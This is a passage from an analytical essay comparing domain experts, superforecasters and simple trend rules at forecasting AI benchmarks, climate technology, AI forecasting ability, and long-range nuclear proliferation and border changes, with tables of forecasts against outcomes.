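| Cost of hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

The superforecasters' forecast for direct air capture was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. If the amount captured doubled every year from 2024, it would reach the superforecasters' forecast in 2029 and the experts' by almost 2030.

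By contrast, specialists' projections for solar power had been much too pessimistic for years. Anyone who therefore expected hydrogen and direct air capture to progress faster than specialists predicted would have been even further off than the specialists were.

On all six AI and climate outcomes, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The two fields had different experts, so the pattern can't come from a few enthusiasts. The experts in Tetlock's early research also overestimated how often the status quo would change, and did so more than outsiders. Superforecasters are taught to start from base rates, which tends to keep their forecasts closer to the past.

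If experts generally expect more change, their advantage on AI is weaker evidence of insight. They may have done better there because AI was the field where change came fastest. Six outcomes are too few to tell, and the experts may have had good specific reasons to expect faster progress, such as knowing about Minerva. But the pattern helps explain why two groups that disagreed so much about AI got nearly the same overall score.

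Experts and superforecasters both forecast too low on AI and too high on climate technology, so averaging the two groups could not have cancelled those errors. The large gain from taking the median probably came mostly from other questions, where people's mistakes differed more.

### Why the simple rules did so well

The institute says the two rules scored well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or slow-moving variables whose trends continued. On unlikely events, a forecaster who gives correct small probabilities usually scores slightly worse than the no-change forecast, and may still do so over 20 such questions. If the events are independent and each has a 3% chance, there is a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) that none of them happens.

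The size of that disadvantage depends on how researchers combine the questions. Suppose a participant gives a 5% chance to a biological attack that does not occur. Their Brier score is 0.0025, while the no-change forecast gets a perfect 0. The same participant gives a 10% chance to an AI breakthrough that does occur. They score 0.81 and the no-change forecast scores 1. The participant does worse than the no-change forecast by 0.0025 on the first question and better by 0.19 on the second. With a plain average, it would take 76 questions like the first to offset the gain from the second, twice as many as the XPT had resolved.

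Researchers often divide the scores on each question by their standard deviation across forecasters, to keep a few surprising outcomes from deciding the whole result. If the standard deviation in this example were 0.01 on the attack and 0.19 on the breakthrough, the no-change forecast would score better by a quarter of a standard deviation on the first question and worse by one on the second. Only four uneventful questions would then be needed to cancel the breakthrough. A set of 38 questions could easily contain enough of them to put the no-change forecast ahead, even if it did terribly on AI.

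In its published summary, the institute gives the overall results in standard deviations but doesn't say whether it rescaled each question in this way. It also doesn't explain how the two algorithms worked, such as how many years of data the trend rule used or how much uncertainty each rule allowed for. It doesn't give the rules' scores by subject either, so readers can't tell from the overall result whether the simple rules beat the forecasters on AI, on climate technology, or only on questions where little changed.

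The missing details matter most for AI benchmarks, because reasonable versions of the trend rule can produce very different forecasts. Before Minerva, the best score on MATH was 7%, and a rule fitted to earlier scores would have predicted slow progress at best. Minerva raised the best score to 50%. A rule that repeated that 43-point jump would then have predicted 93% after the next advance and an impossible 136% after the one after that. A no-change forecast of 50% would have been 19 points too low a year later.

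### Forecasts of quantities that grow

The XPT also asked about the money and computing power used to train AI systems, which can grow exponentially, at least for a while, unlike benchmark scores, which can't go above 100%. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, by Hadshar with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the participants' forecasts with figures that Epoch AI uses in a model of AI progress. "Algorithmic progress" here means better methods that let developers get the same performance from less computing power.

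| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training spending | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 34% to 91.4% |
| Spending after six years at that rate, as a multiple | 1.5 to 1.9 | 1.4 to 2.9 | 5.8 to 49 |
| Yearly algorithmic progress, as a multiple | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 4.5 |

The forecasts for spending growth are far below the past rate. The highest expert rate is little more than half of Epoch AI's lowest. The XPT ranges for algorithmic progress are closer to Epoch AI's but much narrower, even though they are nominally 90% ranges and Epoch AI's are 80% ranges.

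The participants had good reason to expect growth to slow eventually, because spending that rises 91% a year multiplies by more than 600 in ten years, and nobody can pay for that indefinitely. But the superforecasters' forecasts were too low from the start. Their median forecast for spending in 2024 was $35 million, while Epoch AI estimated that spending was already $60 million in 2023. The experts' median for 2024 was also $60 million.

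This looks like exponential growth bias, although, as with the early COVID-19 forecasts, participants could have given the same figures because they expected growth to stop soon. Either way, this problem differs from losing to the no-change rule on rare events. Participants' forecasts of AI spending departed far from the trend, and the early evidence went against them.

### The questions for 2030

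The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. Participants made those forecasts about eight years ahead, so the predictions of the simple extrapolation rules should differ more from each other. A quantity that grows by 40% a year roughly doubles in two years but multiplies by almost 15 in eight. The forecasters' accuracy will also depend more on whether they were right to expect a slowdown.

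One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes about the risks of AI, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If it happens, the experts' log score on the question, where lower is better, will be 2.4 and the superforecasters' 4.6. If it doesn't, the superforecasters will score 0.01 and the experts 0.09, so the experts could beat the superforecasters by far more than they could lose to them. Other questions cover computer research spending in the US, the share of adults in richer countries who are working or looking for work, global temperature, and rare disasters, including the use of nuclear weapons. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030.

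Hydrogen and direct air capture also come up again, and the results will show whether the participants were wrong about the direction of these technologies or only too early. Hydrogen would have to get about 8% cheaper each year to reach the superforecasters' 2024 figure of $4.50 a kilogram by 2030, a little slower than the long-run trend for solar power. Reaching the experts' $3.50 would take a 12% drop each year.

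## Who came closest on AI progress: experts, superforecasters or trend lines?

The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters both underestimated how well AI systems would score on the XPT's AI benchmarks, and that superforecasters were further off. Researchers have since collected many more AI forecasts, and AI has already surpassed some forecasts for 2030.

AI experts have usually forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters, but both groups have usually underestimated it. The best-documented trend line, a projection of when AI would match superforecasters at forecasting, was off by about four months. People who expected the very fastest progress overestimated it. The forecasts that can be checked so far make the experts seem to have expected slower progress than they did.

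### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that rewards accuracy with money, and gave figures for June of each year from 2022 to 2025. These are the results for the first year:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
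|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool AI) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The scores on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress and suspected that most machine-learning researchers had too, but nobody had asked those researchers for forecasts in advance.

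The MATH result came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high.

*AI forecasting two years in* reports how Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023 turned out. The MATH score was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. He judged that Metaculus had done about as well as he had, followed by the XPT's AI experts, then its superforecasters, then Hypermind. This ranking comes from one expert who was grading himself on two questions and had only indirect evidence on the XPT forecasts.

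He had previously thought experts were worse than forecasters at predicting AI progress. He attributed the change partly to effort, since his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while the 2022 experts wrote down numbers and had a small incentive to get them right.

### What the LEAP panel expected

LEAP is a much larger test. The institute recruited 339 experts whom policymakers would likely consult, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists and technical staff at leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). They answer a monthly survey, and typically spent 44 minutes on each of the first three.

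Fewer than half of the LEAP experts work directly on AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. It also includes responses from 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The mix of experts seems to matter little, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the groups.

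Some LEAP questions ask for a quantity on a future date, such as a benchmark score at the end of 2030. Each panelist gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, and the outcome should fall between a well-calibrated panelist's 25th and 75th percentiles half the time. Other questions ask for the probability of an event or the year in which it will happen. A few ask what the panelists themselves will say in some future year, which is easy to confuse with what will be true. The Forecasting Research Institute made this kind of error in its first report and corrected it after readers objected, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

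Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. The experts also disagreed a great deal with one another, which accounted for about half the total variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Forecasts against outcomes

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, an AI writer and LEAP panelist, compares many of these forecasts with what happened. The table combines his figures with those in LEAP's reports.

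| Question | Median forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score in 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | Experts 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| The same, by the end of 2030 | Experts 33% | As above |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
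| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days to solve. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of the experts expected AI to score at least 90% by 2030. AI reached that score in about a year.

A simple trend would have predicted faster progress than the typical expert did, but still slower progress than actually occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a best score of 24% at the start of 2025 and 40.7% at the end. Extending those two figures in a straight line reaches the experts' 75% in early 2028, while assuming the same percentage growth each year reaches it in early 2027. For September 2026, the two methods give about 52% and 59%, but the actual score was 94%. Both methods use the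 year-end figure, which the panel did not have.

LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) tests AI on difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the experts' forecast for 2030 almost as soon as they had made it. A reader commented that the relevant set had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five, though Todd gives a higher score of 53%. The median expert had in effect expected AI to solve two problems by the end of 2026 and five by the end of 2030. That forecast was still far too slow, but with so few problems, a modest improvement can raise the score sharply.

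The third measure comes from METR, a research group that times skilled people on software tasks and finds the longest tasks that an AI can complete with a given success rate. When LEAP asked about it on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a new Anthropic model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

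The panel's forecasts for later years imply an abrupt slowdown. The experts expected the length of tasks AI can manage to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026, doubling about every seven months. But the median expert didn't expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks until 2030, which means doubling only once every two and a half to three years after 2026. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. The XPT's participants had also expected growth in AI spending to drop far below its past rate.

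Here the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, and they had also changed their minds more. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP twice asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is "technology of the decade" and 8 is "technology of the century". The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.17.

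Forecasts can also be wrong because they start from wrong figures. LEAP told its panel that AI assisted 2% of US working hours in late 2024, but later research raised that estimate to 4.1%. Todd reports that most forecasters expected about 4% by the end of 2025, below the actual figure of 5.7%. Their forecast was double the figure they had been shown, and doubling the corrected figure would have given 8.2%, which is too high.

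### A Millennium Prize problem

In December 2024, AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked people who had published at leading conferences when AI would reach various milestones. The results appear in its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. One milestone was solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems. The median date was about 2054, Todd reports. In the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, the researchers had said 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. So the expected date became about four years later during a year in which AI became much better at mathematics.

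In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI agents to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow. The solution came about 28 years earlier than the researchers' median forecast.

LEAP's experts had come closer. In August and September 2025, their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

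A median date decades away still leaves some chance of an early solution. If the chance is the same every year, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026, and LEAP's 60% by 2040 implies about 6% within the first year. Events this unlikely do happen, so if this were the only surprise, it would be weak evidence against either group.

AI progress in biology also surprised forecasters. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The typical answer was 2030 or later, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it. According to Epoch AI, both groups drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with biology.

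### When would AI match superforecasters?

For one milestone, AI forecasting world events as accurately as superforecasters do, people published both a trend line and survey forecasts in advance.

ForecastBench gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which a program writes from data series. One example is whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual over the next 30 days. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Superforecasters answered only one set of questions, in July 2024. AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute adjusts everyone's Brier scores for question difficulty.

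*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI system, where lower is better. The leading systems were improving by about 0.016 a year, which would close the gap in 15 months, in January 2027. The researchers fitted a line to the scores of successive leading models and projected that it would reach the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

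A straight line of this kind can't last, because in about six years it would take AI to a score of 0, which means perfect knowledge of the future. The researchers warned that the last part of the gap might be the hardest to close. They published their line partly to test two predictions from a podcast. The statistician Nate Silver had expected parity in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had expected it in one or two.

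LEAP then asked its panel when AI would surpass the superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports median answers of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public, based on results published in February 2026. The superforecasters gave the earliest date, and they were the domain experts on this question because they knew forecasting best.

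In July 2026 the institute announced the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, searches for recent news, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the system would trail by at least the observed margin about 41% of the time. The figure was 14% to 16% for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

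The straight line was therefore about four months late, well within its interval. Cowen's estimate was right and Silver's was much too slow.

An earlier claim that AI had matched superforecasters would have fallen just outside the interval. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported in November that its system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench questions. But those questions had already resolved, so the system might have found traces of the answers online. The AIA researchers found such leaks in 1.65% of search results. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of work by Metaculus and others, gives the system's Brier score as 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 and says that tests on resolved questions are not conclusive.

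### Matching is not surpassing

LEAP's medians may still prove right, because the panel forecast when AI would surpass superforecasters, and the institute announced only that AI had probably matched them. Superforecasters still held first place on the overall leaderboard in July. On the trend line, AI takes a slight lead immediately after parity and reaches a lead of 0.01, half the gap of October 2025, seven to eight months later. Carried forward from November 2026, the line predicts a 0.01 lead by the middle of 2027, earlier than any of the three medians.

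As with the XPT's overall scores, failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding equality. The institute says that its results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that comparisons with forecasts from 2024 become less reliable over time.

Good Judgment objects more strongly in *Not So Fast*. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses, so it would lose sales if customers decided software was just as good, but its objections still deserve an answer.

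The superforecasters answered in 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update. They normally work in teams, and teams in the Good Judgment Project were 23% more accurate than individuals. Cutting the superforecasters' score of 0.081 by 23% gives 0.062, which AI, improving by 0.016 a year, would need about another 14 months to reach. This probably overstates the handicap, because the benchmark already uses the median of several superforecasters, about eight per question on average. By this estimate, better conditions for the humans would delay parity by about a year.

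Another objection is that some AI systems copy human forecasts. When GPT-4.5 was given a prediction market's price for each question, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave exactly the market's figure. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a claim to match humans may then be circular. This may not matter to someone who only wants an accurate probability, but copying works only on questions that people have already forecast. Good Judgment says that nobody has checked whether the newer systems do the same. Copying can't as easily explain their results on dataset questions, which usually have no market price. AI matched superforecasters on those questions in May 2026.

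One LEAP respondent wrote that with enough attempts, some system would beat the human score by luck. Suppose 20 systems are all slightly worse than superforecasters, and each has a 10% chance of ranking above them anyway. If their results were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one ranked above the superforecasters. The real figure would be lower because systems that answer the same questions have correlated results, but first place on a crowded leaderboard is still weak evidence that a particular system is better than superforecasters.

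Good Judgment also argues that superforecasters do better when data are scarce. It cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. By Good Judgment's account, superforecasters gave the September 2025 cut a 100% chance beforehand, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. At 92%, the market's Brier score would have been 0.006, against 0 for the superforecasters, so their advantage was very small. In early 2026 the company pointed out that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than any AI on market questions, but by July Cassi's system ranked above them on those too.

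### A second test at Metaculus

Metaculus runs a separate contest in which a team of its best forecasters, the "Pros", and a team of the best bots answer the same new questions. This avoids comparing today's AI with people's answers from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores against the Pros, where 0 means a tie.

| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
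| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as evidence that Pros always won by a large margin, but that was true only until mid-2025. Individual Pros still look strong, with four of the ten beating every bot in the summer contest.

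Extrapolating from these scores would have been badly wrong. The Pros' lead grew by about 3.5 points a season over the first four seasons, and a straight line would have put the bots at about −37 by the summer of 2026. Metaculus instead drew a line through AI models' scores by release date, which put bots level with the Pros around June 2027. That line is for models given a single prompt, but the best bots also use search, several rounds of forecasting and other aids. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that these additions are worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Subtracting nine months gives September 2026, close to what happened.

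The change persuaded some doubters, including Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who has since worked with the AI forecasting company Preseen. In August 2025 he thought that AI could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he calls the two close, but says tournament wins by bots are "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. The blogger Scott Alexander goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), which says that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. Researchers don't yet know how well this carries over to other kinds of question, such as what would happen if a particular party won an election.

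### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some people expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over the work of programmers and then becoming far more capable than humans by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimate in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At 65%, a change that the scenario placed 12 months ahead takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16.

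The scenario's largest errors involved both finance and technology. It predicted that OpenAI's value would rise from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025, but the company did not reach that value until October, so the rise happened at about a third of the predicted speed. It also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. Its revenue forecast for OpenAI was slightly too low, at $18 billion against an actual figure of about $20 billion.

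These grades are self-assigned, and they depend on the method: weighting every prediction equally gives an average pace of 75% for 2025, not 65%. Even so, a scenario that many readers thought wildly fast came closer on several measures than the median forecasts of expert panels. Todd makes a similar point about the leaders of AI companies, whose promises for the next six months tended to come true in six to 18 months. But such promises are often vague, and nobody listed them all in advance.

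According to Todd, forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now were right, and they included most of those who underestimated the benchmarks. A no-change forecast would also have been right, so their success does not show special insight. An older analysis from Open Philanthropy similarly found that forecasters had underestimated AI's benchmark scores but overestimated other measures, including supercomputer performance and publication counts.

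### The surprisingly-early bias

Most of the evidence against the experts comes from questions that resolved sooner than expected. Such questions make even perfectly calibrated forecasters seem to underestimate the pace of progress.

Suppose an expert gives each of 100 AI milestones an even chance of arriving within ten years, and those odds are exactly right. If each milestone has the same chance of arriving every year until it does, about seven will arrive in the first year, as the expert's forecasts implied. The expert's median date for those seven was at least nine years too late, so a critic who looked only at them and ignored the other 93 would wrongly conclude that the expert badly underestimates AI.

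The same thing happens with scores and revenue. A record benchmark score can only rise, so a forecast for 2030 can prove too low in 2026 but can't prove too high until 2030. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro have already passed the experts' 2030 medians. LEAP's experts also expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips, but we won't know for years whether those forecasts are too high.

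A fairer test uses questions with a fixed date and counts all of them. In a survey run by the AI Digest website, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's account includes these results:

| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
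| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too high and three were clearly too low. The revenue forecast started from an out-of-date figure, but even tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion. Epoch AI thinks some people got Cybench wrong because they didn't extend the existing trend.

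These forecasters were not a typical panel, since most came from the AI Digest's followers and half expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Belief in fast progress does not seem to have made them more accurate, because those who expected this later did slightly better, though not significantly so. Their results can't vindicate LEAP's experts, who answered different questions, but they show that the errors look much more mixed when slow outcomes are also counted.

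The bias also can't explain every underestimate. Steinhardt's contests and the XPT's benchmark questions had fixed dates, and AI beat the forecasts on three of Steinhardt's four benchmarks in the first year and on all three of the XPT's. LEAP's question about LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 also had a fixed date. Experts expected a score of 14%, and AI had scored more than twice that by about the start of the year. LEAP's other questions about the end of 2026 resolve within weeks, including any on which AI did worse than the panel expected.

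## Does specialist knowledge help at ten to twenty-five years?

Almost all the AI forecasts scored so far looked only a few years ahead. Scored forecasts over longer horizons are rare because someone has to record probabilities and then wait decades. The best evidence comes from questions Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. He and his colleagues scored the answers after the last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

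Experts on nuclear proliferation beat both well-informed generalists and the simple rules at 10 and 25 years. Experts on borders did no better than generalists, though both groups beat the simple rules. The study was small, and the proliferation result depends heavily on three countries.

### The questions

Thirteen people answered the nuclear questions in 1988, four of them proliferation experts. The 34 participants in 1997 included eleven proliferation experts and nine border experts, and some people belonged to both groups. In both years, participants considered 20 countries, plus terrorists and other non-state groups as a single candidate. They gave the probability that each candidate would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, and confirm this with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Most people finished in about an hour.

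Three countries did so. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. (India had already exploded a device in 1974 but had not declared itself a nuclear power.) Pakistan and North Korea were on both years' lists and India only on the first, so the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 questions about the next 25 years, or 12%.

The border questions, which Tetlock asked only in 1997, covered 40 possible changes, such as a secession from Sudan or a shift in the border between Russia and Ukraine. Nine of them, or 23%, happened within 25 years.

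### Nuclear proliferation

The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Years ahead | Experts | Generalists | No change | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| All | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

At 10 and 25 years, the experts' error was at most half that of the base-rate forecast. At five years they tied with the rules, because only one of the 42 questions had a positive outcome by then. Across all horizons, they beat the generalists by 0.40 standard deviations.

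The base-rate forecast was perfectly calibrated because it used a frequency known only in hindsight, so forecasters could beat it only by discriminating better between countries. A real forecaster would have had to guess the frequency. If the true frequency is 12%, giving every country 12% scores 0.105, 20% scores 0.111, and 30% scores 0.138, which is worse than forecasting no change.

The experts' discrimination was good, accounting for 59% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 30% for the generalists. The figure was only 13% for experts' forecasts three to five years ahead in *Expert Political Judgment*, but the nuclear list included easier cases, such as Sweden.

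In a reply to three commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, published the average 25-year forecasts for individual countries:

| Country | Experts | Generalists | Declared and tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
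| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |

The generalists knew which five countries to worry about, but gave each of them roughly even odds of getting nuclear weapons. The experts gave higher odds to the three that did get them than to Iran and Iraq, although they too thought Iran was slightly more likely than not to succeed.

No-change and base-rate forecasts are weak benchmarks here because they give Pakistan and Sweden the same probability. A better simple rule would have used public information about weapons programmes. The researchers name North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya as countries with active programmes, and India and Israel as countries with undeclared bombs. Giving each of these seven a 50% chance and every other country 0% would have scored about 0.07 over 25 years, slightly better than the generalists' 0.08 but worse than the experts' 0.05. This is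 only a rough check, because such a rule is easy to devise now that the outcomes are known, but it suggests that the experts knew more than which countries had programmes.

### Did the experts cry wolf?

Tetlock and colleagues found that proliferation experts overestimated proliferation by an average of one percentage point and generalists by three. They had expected the experts to exaggerate the danger, since alarm makes their subject seem more important. When experts gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

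These percentages are the share of each group's alarms that were false, so they depend on the number of both true and false alarms. The published counts, which exclude forecasts of exactly 50%, also show how often each group raised an alarm when a country went nuclear and when one didn't.

| Forecasts above 50% | Experts | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Share that proved wrong | 15 of 66 (23%) | 37 of 83 (45%) |
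| When the country did not go nuclear | 15 of 789 (1.9%) | 37 of 1,683 (2.2%) |
| When the country did go nuclear | 51 of 69 (74%) | 46 of 111 (41%) |

Experts and generalists both rarely predicted that a country would go nuclear when it did not. The experts' predictions that a country would go nuclear were more reliable, mainly because they identified far more of the countries that did. Generalists often avoided committing themselves, answering exactly 50% in 49 of their 160 forecasts about those countries.

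*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed six decades of nuclear predictions and found that most were too pessimistic, especially those made by independent experts rather than intelligence agencies. In 1963 President Kennedy projected 25 or more nuclear states, but by 2023 there were nine. The 15 experts in Tetlock's study may therefore have been better calibrated than their profession usually was, or they may have learned from its mistakes.

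### Borders

Border experts had no such advantage over generalists.

| Years ahead | Experts | Generalists | No change | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| All | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The small difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Both groups forecast future borders better than both simple rules at every horizon, so informed people knew something that the rules did not capture, but specialising in the subject did not help.

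Their error grew by about 0.005 a year, two and a half times as fast as it did for proliferation. By 25 years they were only slightly ahead of the base-rate forecast. The gap looks even smaller on the log score, where both groups scored 0.51 and always forecasting the true frequency of 23% would have scored about 0.53.

Both groups also underestimated change, the experts by an average of three percentage points and the generalists by two. In *Expert Political Judgment*, experts had overestimated it.

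In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast concludes from the two results that expertise "appears overrated". He suggests that it helped with proliferation because building a bomb is a technical problem, and someone who only follows the news tends to underestimate its difficulty. Forecasting border disputes takes less technical knowledge. Another commentator, Treisman, argues that expertise helps most when events follow causes that are regular but not obvious. Generalists can also see obvious causes, and nobody can predict events that are too irregular. Borders change for many different local reasons, and few people are experts on both Sri Lanka and Ukraine.

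The third commentator, Solingen, suggests that the generalists relied too much on a popular theory of international relations that threatened states will seek their own weapons if they can. The country forecasts partly support this. Generalists gave South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, Egypt and Saudi Arabia higher probabilities than experts did, though never above 14%.

Experts may not need much specialist knowledge to forecast better than generalists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the answers to four questions might reproduce most of the experts' forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether pressure or aid could make it stop. They propose giving generalists a checklist of this kind in a new tournament running from 2024 to 2049. If generalists with the checklist match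 the experts, a simple rule based on it might do so too.

### Adding up risk over time

Long-range forecasts also require people to work out how risk accumulates. If an event has probability f in each period, the chance that it does not happen in one period is 1 − f. If the periods are independent, the chance that it never happens in T periods is (1 − f)^T, so the chance that it happens at least once is

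1 − (1 − f)^T

At 1% a year, this gives 63.4% over a century.

Tetlock and colleagues compounded each person's five-year forecast to calculate what their longer-range forecasts should have been. Someone who gave 20% for five years should give 36% for ten years (two periods) and 67% for 25 (five periods). Adding the risks would give 40% and 100%. On average, people's longer-range forecasts were 8 percentage points away from the compounded figures and 10 points away from the sums. People were less consistent than these averages suggest, because 65% of all forecasts were 0, and someone who answers 0 at every horizon fits both methods perfectly.

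People whose first forecast was 10% or more usually raised their later ones too little. Proliferation experts came closest to the formula. The researchers suspect that people stayed too close to their first answer, but they also note that the formula assumes a constant risk, which can be wrong. In 1997, one participant thought North Korea was five to ten years from a bomb, and it tested its first one nine years later. Someone with that view should give a low five-year probability and a high ten-year one, which doesn't fit the formula.

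### Forecasts of nuclear war

In 1997 Tetlock also asked the 34 participants how likely someone was to use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table gives the average forecasts of the proliferation experts and the other participants. The "constant risk" columns show what each group's ten-year figure would imply for the longer periods if the annual risk stayed the same.

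| Years ahead | Experts | Constant risk | Generalists | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
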